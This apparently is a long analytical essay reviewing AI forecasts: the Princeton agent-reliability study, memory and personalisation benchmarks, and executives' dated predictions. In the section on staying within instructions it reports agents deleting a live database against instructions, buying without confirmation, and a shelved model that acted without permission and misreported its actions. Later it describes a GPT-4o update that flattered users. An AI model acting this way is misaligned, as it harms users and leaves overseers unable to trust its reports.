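An agent that spends money or edits files can do more damage than a wrong fact in a chat, which is often easy to correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Princeton University, is the most detailed attempt to measure how reliable such agents are. The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

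Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The group also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the group asked the agent how confident it was, and it used another language model to check for broken rules.

The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2. Because repeated failure counts as consistent, an inaccurate agent can score as high as an accurate one. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, agents with 12.9% and 79.2% accuracy both have a consistency of 0.84.

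#### Did consistency rise as fast as accuracy?

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports each agent's combined scores on the two benchmarks. The table below averages these scores separately for the five least accurate and the five most accurate agents. Discrimination is the probability that an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best possible value for every score is 1.

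| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Consistency improved less than accuracy. The more accurate group's failure rate is about two-thirds lower, but the gap between its consistency score and a perfect 1 is only about one-third smaller. The table sorts agents by accuracy, not by date, but Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern over 24 months of releases. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and does not always use the same one.

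Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes OpenAI's newest model at the January 2026 deadline, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a successor from later that year. Between the two models, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, but consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Part of the accuracy gain may come from different reasoning settings, since Princeton also tested a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons for longer. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had a consistency of just 0.60, and neither it nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable overall than the model before it.

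Calibration and discrimination also improved at different rates. An agent can be well calibrated without helping anyone tell its successes from its failures. GPT-5.5's discrimination on τ-bench was 0.72. If that figure also applied to 10,000 answers to a single question, only one of them good, a user reading them in ranked order would have to get through about 28% of the bad answers, or 2,800, before reaching the good one. This is only a rough guide, because Princeton measured discrimination between tasks and not between answers to the same question, but it shows how far selection still was from what Altman wanted.

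#### How much the results can support

The Princeton results come from two benchmarks with one harness for each, and 26 airline tasks is a small number. The group also had to correct two problems in its earlier work. Agents could sometimes find the answers to GAIA in a file on the test machine or on public websites, and the first consistency formula wrongly gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores from 30% to 75% under that formula in *New Paper*. These scores were in effect the share of tasks with five identical results. Correcting the formula raised the scores but did not change the group's conclusion that reliability was rising slowly.

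Consistency may matter less as a separate concern once agents are very accurate, because an agent with 99% accuracy cannot have a consistency score below 0.96, however its failures are spread. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle, but they think an agent working alone where mistakes have serious consequences needs an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999%. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not believe this forecast, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Their results cannot test this, since the most accurate agent in the study succeeded on only 80% of tasks.

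Reliability does not always improve, even slowly, from one model to the next. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. The newer model did worse on exact success, repeated success and avoiding unrequested changes. Toloka tested the models at different times and could not rule out hidden changes in OpenAI's service, so its result is weaker evidence than Princeton's.

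### Staying within instructions

Failures to follow instructions can do much more harm than ordinary mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without asking for confirmation as it was supposed to.

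On the Princeton tests, newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. GPT-5.5 still broke a rule in about 6% of its airline tasks. If violations are independent, an agent with that rate has about a 73% chance of at least one violation in 20 tasks. The rate for GPT-5.2 was about 5%, so it did not improve between the two models, even though accuracy rose substantially.

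On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, or used outside services when this could be unsafe.

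These two changes may have the same cause. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles can also teach it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off of this kind and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In some tests the model also misreported what it had done. For a user this is worse than a wrong fact about the world, because people rely on an agent's report to find out whether something went wrong.

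### The verdict on each meaning

Altman was right about average accuracy. By January 2026 a user's first answer from a leading model was much more likely to be correct than one from GPT-4, especially in mathematics and programming. It is harder to say whether that answer was as good as the best of 10,000 from GPT-4, since a proper test would require 10,000 GPT-4 answers to every question. The stricter aim of a model giving the best of its own 10,000 answers every time had not been met by the deadline or by December 2026. For every model they tested, Princeton researchers found a substantial gap between how often it solved a task at least once in *k* attempts (pass@*k*) and how often it solved the task in all *k* attempts (pass^*k*).

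Consistency improved only a little. This does not contradict Altman, who called an increase in reliability important without saying how large it would be. But the gain falls far short of the "each time" that he said users wanted.

Models did get better at signalling when their answers might be wrong, but later than forecast. Sutskever had expected a lot of improvement in admitting ignorance by March 2025. That April, OpenAI released two models that hallucinated more than o1 on OpenAI's own test, and the clear improvement came with GPT-5 in August. Suleyman's stronger prediction about hallucinations was wrong. Models' stated confidence has since become much better calibrated on average, but it is still a poor guide to which answers are wrong. GPT-5.2's discrimination on the airline tasks was 0.57, barely better than chance.

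Neither Altman nor Sutskever mentioned staying within instructions in the remarks on reliability discussed here, probably because the chatbots of 2023 could do little without a person. Agents broke fewer rules in 2026 than in 2024, but they also had more access to money, files and outside systems, so each violation could do more harm. OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product over this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra is strong evidence that models do not automatically get better at staying within instructions as they become more capable.

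## How the personalisation milestone turned out

The last two items on Altman's list were a choice of styles and assumptions, and the use of a person's own data. By January 2026 OpenAI had released features for both. How well those features adapted ChatGPT to their users is less certain, because personalisation is hard to measure and forecasters seem to have paid it little attention.

### Four ways to adapt a model to one user

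An AI company usually gives all its customers the same model. To adapt it to one customer, the company can change either the text the model receives or the model itself.

The simplest method is a set of written instructions. A user writes "answer briefly and use metric units" in the settings, and the software adds this to every conversation. The model can follow any rule the user puts into words, but it learns nothing from experience, so someone who finds jokes irritating but never says so will keep getting them.

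With stored facts, the system writes the notes. It may record that the user is vegetarian, and the software then adds that note to later prompts. The user doesn't have to plan ahead, but a short note leaves out most of the conversation it came from. It can also go out of date. If the user changes jobs, the system has to detect the change and replace the old note.

Retrieval keeps the original conversations or files and searches them when the user asks for something. A common version works like this:

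1. The software splits the material into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It turns the user's new request into numbers in the same way.
3. It finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request and adds them to the prompt.

This works well when the request resembles the passage that answers it. It works less well when, for example, a user asks for a restaurant for a work dinner and had mentioned a colleague's wheelchair only in an earlier conversation about office lifts. Questions such as "how often did I go running last year?" are also difficult, because the answer is spread over many passages.

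The fourth method changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Retraining a whole model for each customer would cost far too much, but LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA trains two thin grids, one *d* by *r* and the other *r* by *d*, and adds their product to the original. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many.

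Changed weights can hold a habit that is hard to describe, such as how a particular editor likes to rearrange paragraphs, and they take up no room in the prompt. But nobody can easily read them to see what the model has learned about a user, or remove a single fact on request. Training on new material can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. The best-known assistants have relied mainly on the other three methods.

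### Remembering facts and learning on the job

Continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training has ended, requires more than storing facts. If an assistant stores the fact that a client rejected the March report because the charts were too small, it can make the charts bigger in April. A person who had worked for the same client for a year would also have become better at predicting what the client would reject, including faults that nobody had yet mentioned.

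Language models can do a little of this. If the prompt contains twenty of the client's past comments, a model may infer a pattern that the client didn't state in any of them. But it has to infer it again in each new conversation, and only from the comments that fit in the prompt.

Altman has suggested that a large enough prompt would be sufficient. In *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), a talk published by Sequoia Capital, he described his ideal as a very small reasoning model with a trillion tokens (word fragments) of context. The context would hold every conversation, book and email in a person's life, and the weights would never change. He said that OpenAI could not build this yet. The GPT-5 models accept 400,000 tokens, according to an OpenAI page cited in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory. A trillion is 2.5 million times as many. The text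 of 50,000 words read and heard each day for 80 years would take only about two billion tokens, but that is still about 5,000 times GPT-5's limit.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) regard long prompts and retrieval as workarounds for the lack of long-term memory. They argue that long prompts take a lot of compute, can overload a model's attention, and do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They think retrieval can find facts in a database but cannot replace a memory that develops with use. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module, such as a LoRA addition, that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

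The disagreement is about whether a model that rereads its notes can do everything that a model changed by experience can do. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published by the consultancy Forrester in September 2026, gives a partial answer. It notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software tools while playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but that its learning "dies with the run". It adds that current models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months. This is the analysts' judgement, not a test result.

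### A score of zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which was GPT-5's only zero.

Testers must run the memory tests with external tools switched off, in a separate session from the one in which the system received the information. One percentage point of the total is for "personalization adherence", or applying a user's preferences consistently and without a reminder. For example, a user tells the system always to use the Oxford comma, and to sign emails to a partner differently from formal ones. After a week's worth of other experience, the tester asks for a piece of writing and checks whether it follows the rules. The other nine points cover tasks such as recalling a story, a face or a multi-step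 procedure, often after 48 hours.

The zero probably describes the underlying model and not the product built around it, because by 2025 ChatGPT could store a preference about commas and apply it in a new conversation. The rules don't mention ChatGPT's memory feature, but they forbid tools such as internet search, and the paper treats retrieval in general as a way to hide a missing ability. The score is therefore misleading for a customer who wants to know whether ChatGPT will remember a punctuation rule, but more informative for an employer who wants to know whether the model will get better at a job by doing it.

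Other researchers accepted the zeros but objected to how they count toward the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a system with no lasting memory could still earn nine points for scoring 90% on speed, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces ordinary averages with ones that fall sharply when any part is weak. For example, GPT-5 scored 67 and 0 on the two parts of memory retrieval. The ordinary average of these scores is 33.5, but one of the new measures gives 0.1.

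In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). A model with no long-term memory cannot score above 90%, so passing 95% requires more than half of the memory points, even with full marks on everything else. Khoja and Hiscott think this requires a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, whereas ordinary engineering could probably fix the other weaknesses. But personalisation is worth only one point, so a model could pass 95% without it.

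### What the companies released

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI lets ChatGPT users write lasting instructions |
| February 2024 | OpenAI begins testing stored memories in ChatGPT, which reach free users that September |
| February 2025 | Google's Gemini begins to recall past conversations for subscribers |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT begins to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, and Microsoft announces memory for its assistant, Copilot |
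| August 2025 | OpenAI begins connecting ChatGPT to Gmail and Google Calendar in ordinary chats |
| September–October 2025 | Anthropic gives Claude a memory, first for businesses and then for other paying users |
| 11 January 2026 | Altman's two years end, counted from the podcast's release |
| May 2026 | Google announces Gemini Intelligence for Android phones |
| June 2026 | Apple presents Siri AI |
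| September 2026 | Meta launches Muse, a personal agent |

OpenAI therefore met the lenient version of both items with months to spare, and it had met the first before Altman spoke to Gates.

Altman thought memory had made a real difference. In the 2025 talk he said some young people rarely made life decisions without asking ChatGPT, whose memory covered everyone they had discussed with it. He was describing his own product to an audience of founders and investors, and he gave no figures.

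The products of 2026 went further and could act on personal information as well as answer questions about it. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes Gemini Intelligence as able to order food, book rides and fill shopping baskets, using information from other apps. Meta gave Muse its own virtual computer and browser so that it could send emails and book travel. These agents are closer to Altman's example of booking appointments as the user would like, but they arrived after his deadline. Their announcements also do not show how often the user would have made the same choice.

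### Apple's two-year wait for Siri

Apple promised the same kind of assistant in June 2024, when it demonstrated a new version of Siri at its developers' conference. Siri would have "personal context", meaning it could search a user's emails, messages, files and photos. For example, a user could ask it to find the books a friend had recommended without remembering whether the friend had sent a text or an email.

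Apple planned to release this feature in iOS 18, the iPhone software that came out in September 2024. In March 2025 it postponed the feature. According to MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026), the underlying architecture was not good enough. The next version of the iPhone software came out in September 2025 without the feature. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models.

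On 8 June 2026 Apple presented the assistant again, as Siri AI. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) called it an entirely new version of Siri. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported a public release date 27 months after the first demonstration. Apple still labelled Siri AI a "beta", or unfinished version, and offered it only in English. Gizmodo's *Here's When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* said that French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish were due in October.

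Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) said the assistant would be available in the European Union on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not, at first, on iPhones or iPads. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to competitors, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals. A question about whether Siri AI had been released by the end of September 2026 would therefore need to specify the device and the country.

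Early tests suggest that the main feature works, with gaps. News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026) reports on a June trial of the first test version. Siri found the deadline for cancelling a hotel booking in the user's own data, but would not answer questions about physical activity even though it had access to the Health app. It also misunderstood some non-American accents.

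Apple's delay is a useful comparison for Altman's forecast. A company's control over a product makes a forecast easier to fulfil, but the company can still miss the date. Apple controlled the phone, the operating system and many of the apps that held the data, and it had announced a product plan with a date, but it still finished about a year after iOS 18 was replaced. In June 2024 most informed people would probably have given Apple a good chance of releasing the feature by the end of 2025.

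### Suleyman's claim about memory

Mustafa Suleyman, who had predicted the end of hallucinations, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI division in 2024. That October, in a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, he said assistants with "really good long-term memory" were about a year away. He meant assistants that could recall a user's conversations, projects and problems.

Suleyman made a bolder claim to the Indian outlet Times Techies, which Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes. He said that Microsoft had prototypes with "near infinite memory", so that the system "just doesn't forget". Fanatical Futurist gives 2025 as the date when AI would have such a memory, but in the quoted words Suleyman describes prototypes and gives no year. Neither quotation promises that memory would be solved in 2025.

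Microsoft announced memory for Copilot in April 2025, in Suleyman's post *Your AI Companion*. He told the Associated Press at the time that everyone would have a personal AI companion, and that it "will adapt to you" (*Microsoft's AI division head wants to create a lasting relationship*, AP News, 2025). By October 2025, a year after the BBC interview, the assistants of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all recall something from earlier conversations. His forecast to the BBC came true if that counts as "really good", but the benchmarks of 2025 suggest it did not if the phrase means that an assistant reliably uses what it has stored.

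### Tests of whether systems use what they know

LongMemEval, a benchmark released in October 2024, tests recall with 500 questions about simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. Some questions require the system to combine details from several conversations or to notice that a fact has changed. Others are about something the user never mentioned, and the correct response is to say that the user didn't mention it. In the paper's small trial, ChatGPT answered about 58% of questions correctly when it had to rely on its memory feature. GPT-4o, the model behind it, answered about 92% correctly when it received the whole history in one prompt, so the main weakness was the memory feature rather than the model's ability to understand the conversations.

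By early 2026 several companies that sell memory software were claiming scores above 90% on LongMemEval's standard version. They ran the tests themselves, with different models and harnesses, so the scores are hard to compare. But the scores suggest that recall of facts from simulated conversations was close to saturation.

PrefEval, from early 2025, tests whether a model acts on a preference the user stated earlier in the conversation. For example, a user might say that they never fly and later ask how to spend a weekend in Madrid. An answer that starts with cheap flights fails. With no reminder, most of the models tested followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time after only ten turns of unrelated conversation. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped considerably. The preference was still in the prompt, so more storage would not have solved the problem.

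PersonaMem, also from 2025, adds preferences that change over time. A model is given up to 60 conversations with a simulated user and must choose which of four replies best suits the user now. Leading models of the time chose correctly in about half of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. A second version, published in December 2025, mostly uses preferences that the user implies rather than states. Leading models, including GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%. A much smaller model, which the researchers trained for the task and gave its own memory, scored 55%.

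The second PersonaMem result came a month before Altman's deadline, so it is the best evidence here of how well models could personalise by then. It suggests that systems were much better at recalling facts about a user than at deciding which facts mattered, though the comparison with LongMemEval is rough because the tests use different questions and scoring. The small model's success also suggests that developers could improve on this result by training models for the task, without waiting for a breakthrough in continual learning.

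### Why "better personalised" is hard to score

When users want different things, the average satisfaction rate can make a system look more personalised than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 users like short answers and 40 like long ones. A system that gives everyone short answers satisfies 60% of them without using any information about individual users. If a personalised system satisfies 75%, its memory has added 15 percentage points.

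User satisfaction can also rise because a model flatters people. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, praised poor ideas and agreed with people too readily. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In May, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

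Memory seems to have played a small part. OpenAI had extended ChatGPT's memory to past conversations only about two weeks earlier, which made it a plausible cause. The company said that a user's stored memories could make the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory still poses a risk, because a system with a record of a user's opinions can agree with them more precisely, and the user may rate this as excellent personalisation.

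One way to distinguish real adaptation from general flattery would be to test the system twice, once with the user's own stored information and once with a stranger's. Real adaptation should work much better with the user's own information, while general flattery should please the user about equally both times. This test would not catch flattery aimed at the user's own opinions. Detecting that would require tasks in which the user's preference conflicts with the correct answer, such as reviewing a tax return that contains a mistake when the user wants to hear that it is right.

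Outside researchers can rarely run such tests on real users, because the companies hold the conversations and have good privacy reasons not to share them. PersonaMem and LongMemEval therefore use simulated users, who are probably more consistent than people. A real user may say they want blunt criticism and then dislike getting it. OpenAI or Google could measure this across millions of customers, but they choose which results to publish.

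### A gap in the forecasting record

Resolvable forecasts about personalisation are hard to find. Steinhardt's contest covered mathematics, general knowledge and vision, where the right answer is the same for every user. The closest question with written rules appears to be a play-money market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, which stood at 39% in October 2025. A yes resolution requires a major new idea that makes general language models better at learning from the material in front of them. A model that learned from its programming mistakes could meet this requirement without adapting to any user, and a product could become much more personal without meeting it.

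According to *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), a post on the personal blog gu-log, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic made a related prediction on a podcast, saying that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way in 2026". He gave no test for "satisfying". Both his prediction and the market's question were still open on 4 December 2026, with less than four weeks left.

The personalisation forecasts did not include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them or compare lab leaders with superforecasters, as the 2022 tournament allowed for mathematics. Most were executives' predictions of features that their own companies intended to build. Once PersonaMem's second version appeared, forecasters could have been given a better question: whether a released model would score 80% on it by 31 December 2026, with one attempt at each question, a named harness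 and an outside tester. The best score for a leading model was then 48%, so the answer would have been uncertain.

Altman's two items came true as he worded them. The strict versions, with their 95% thresholds, are harder to judge. PersonaMem's scores make it unlikely that ChatGPT followed users' chosen styles and assumptions that often by January 2026, although a stated choice of style is easier to follow than an implied preference. Judging the appointments would require testing on real calendars and asking users whether they would have made the same appointments.

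## Lab leaders' dated claims that fell due in 2025 and 2026

Few executives gave a firm date for personalisation, but they did date several bolder claims about AI as a whole. Four of the deadlines below passed between September 2025 and September 2026. The sequence of predictions that Altman set out in June 2025 runs to the end of 2027. None of the speakers specified how to judge whether their claims had come true, so each verdict depends on how one interprets the wording.

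### Musk on AI smarter than any human

In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Two months later, when asked how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), a review of such claims by the anonymous website Intelligibberish. Both predictions therefore fell due on 31 December 2025.

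Musk presumably meant that AI would match or beat the best people at most mental work, since chess programs had already surpassed everyone at one mental task in the 1990s. AI systems were far from that standard at the deadline. GPT-5 had scored 57% in Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of AI with a well-educated adult.

Musk's claim looks less far-fetched in December 2026, after a year in which AI systems proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations. But the "barely competent" AGI that Forrester described in September is far from being smarter than any human.

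Musk's forecast scores poorly even allowing for the word "probably". If he meant 70%, his Brier score is 0.49, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) adds that he has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running. Anyone who keeps repeating a forecast may eventually be right, but the earlier misses still count. Four wrong forecasts at 70% followed by one right one would give an average Brier score of 0.41.

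### Altman on agents that "join the workforce"

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The first prediction is easy to meet, because a company only has to give an agent some work. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and others sold agents that could browse the web or write software. In June Altman wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived.

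The evidence is much weaker for the second half, which requires a noticeable effect on what companies produce. Todd reports that 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected about 4%. But the 5.7% includes tasks such as improving an email with a chatbot, so agents must have done a smaller share.

Even at OpenAI, an early adopter with free access to its own agents, the agents had not changed most people's work by the deadline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median member of its research staff used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Until June, all the agents together ran for fewer hours than the staff worked.

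By mid-August they ran for about three times as many. If other companies follow OpenAI, Altman may have been wrong mainly about the year. But as of October 2026, Todd saw no large effects on employment or GDP.

### Amodei on 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that "in three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI might write essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline was about 10 September 2025.

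He was wrong if "the code" means code in general, which is the most natural reading. Around the start of 2026, Google, which builds its own coding models, still put the AI-written share of its code at only about half. Altman said in December 2026 that people had not yet generally been using models to build whole applications when the year began.

Amodei has since defended the claim for a smaller group, saying in October 2025 that it was true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He repeated this to Patel in early 2026. Intelligibberish describes this as quietly changing the prediction after its deadline. The change matters a great deal to the result. For example, if AI writes 90% of the code at companies that together produce one million lines, and 30% at companies that together produce 99 million, it writes 30.6% of the total.

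The share also depends on when someone counts the lines. Programmers merge code when they accept it into the version of a program that their company keeps. Imagine a team whose AI tools generate 9,000 lines while its engineers type 1,000:

| What the team counts | Lines by AI | Lines by people | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code generated | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Code merged, after the team discards 6,000 AI lines | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |
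| Code merged, if engineers also rewrite 1,000 of the remaining AI lines | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

Amodei described AI as "writing" code, which fits any of these rows. None of the rows measures how much work the AI saved, because the lines that people still write may be the hardest ones. AI tools can also use 50 lines where an engineer would have used 20, which raises AI's share of the code without getting more done.

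Outsiders can't verify the claim because most companies keep their code private. The reported shares come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic and Google both sell coding tools. A company could report an accurate figure and still choose the most flattering measure. To grade the claim fairly, someone would have had to specify in March 2025 which companies to include, at what stage to count the code, and who would audit the figures.

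### Altman on insights and robots

In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

The lenient version of the first prediction was already true when he made it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system found a way to multiply certain small matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps than any previously known method. A stricter version would require an AI system to solve a well-known open problem that specialists had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture met that standard in May 2026, more than seven months before the deadline.

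Altman deserves credit for this prediction. Todd, who follows AI closely, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind by December 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. Altman expected that gap to close soon, though his prediction was too vague to compare directly with Todd's.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, predicted that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, from hypothesis to finished paper, by autumn 2026. Several groups reported discoveries, but the report gave its forecast only partial credit because scientists did not broadly agree that the discoveries were significant.

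Altman's robot prediction is open until the end of 2027. He presumably meant robots that can do many different jobs in unfamiliar places, but he named no job, place or success rate. Read literally, the prediction was already true when he made it, because factories have used robots to weld cars for decades.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's plans in a livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. It would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

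It was unclear how the intern would be judged or who was meant to use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described it as a system designed to speed up human research significantly, but did not say by how much. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* assumed that the public would be able to use it. OpenAI eventually judged the goal by what its own staff were doing.

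OpenAI's definition of the intern became clearer as the deadline approached. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki described a system that could handle delegated tasks that would take a person a few days. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It now defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki had also said that people would stay in charge, but limiting the tasks to well-defined ones makes the goal easier.

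Altman also dropped his hedge. In October 2025 he had called the goal only plausible. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September 2026, Altman said the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months.

#### The evidence OpenAI gave

Most of OpenAI's figures measure how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. These figures don't measure how useful the work was, because eight hours spent on a useless experiment count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

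Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 days of running time as more than three days of "research output". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) more carefully described the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. Kahn also wrote that several teams had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with technical problems. OpenAI said that attendance had fallen at several teams' sessions, but that only one team had stopped holding them.

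OpenAI also reported that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Agents may have contributed to the increase, but the company noted that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

Measurements of success are closer to what the goal requires. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had completed their tasks, and left out uncertain results. Its staff had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

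#### Grading one's own milestone

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI could have made its result look better at any of these stages without reporting a false number. For example, the definition uses the word "can" but gives no success rate, so a system that completes only one three-day task in 20 could meet it, as could one that completes 19.

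OpenAI published its deadline 11 months ahead, so a failure would have been public. It also published figures that weaken its case and warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its measures suggest. These are good reasons to believe the numbers, but an independent judge might still have reached a different verdict, since even an honest company has to decide what counts as meeting its goal.

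Gear Live suggests watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. This would be a fairer test than spending on agents, but more computing power or more staff could also speed up releases. A direct test would use perhaps 100 research tasks that had taken skilled people two to five days. An outside group would choose the tasks, give the system one attempt at each and grade the results against a pass mark announced in advance. On the evidence so far, OpenAI probably met its own loose definition, but nobody knows how its system would do on such a test.

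### Six months that took six to 18

Todd concludes that company leaders were the main group to overestimate recent progress, though only slightly. He says anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted progress pretty well. The table below compares his assessment with the claims above, as of 4 December 2026.

| Claim | Months allowed | Months taken, lenient reading | Months taken, strict reading |
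|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: smarter than any human | 22 | already true of chess | not reached after 32 |
| Altman: agents in the workforce | 12 | 12 or fewer | not shown after almost 23 |
| Amodei: 90% of code | 6 | about 7, by his own account | not shown after 20 |
| Altman: novel insights | 19 | already true | 11 |
| OpenAI: research intern | 11 | 10, by its own account | untested |

Amodei's claim is the only one with a six-month limit. It fits Todd's range if Anthropic's code alone is enough to satisfy it. If Amodei meant everyone's code, the 18 months ended in September 2026 without good evidence that he was right.

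It is unclear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. Musk has until the summer of 2029 if it allows three times the original period, but only until the end of this month if it allows a delay of up to a year. The more generous version is hard to fail, so passing it is weak evidence of a leader's foresight.

The result also depends on which claims are included. The last two in the table make leaders' timing look accurate, while Musk's claim and Suleyman's prediction about hallucinations make their forecasts look very unreliable. In March 2026 Intelligibberish counted no clean successes, one prediction that came true on a technicality, three clear failures and one still undecided. Todd's assessment in October was much more favourable. Seven months of rapid progress explain some of the difference, but sceptics are also more likely to remember failed predictions, and people who think AI is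 underestimated are more likely to remember successful ones.

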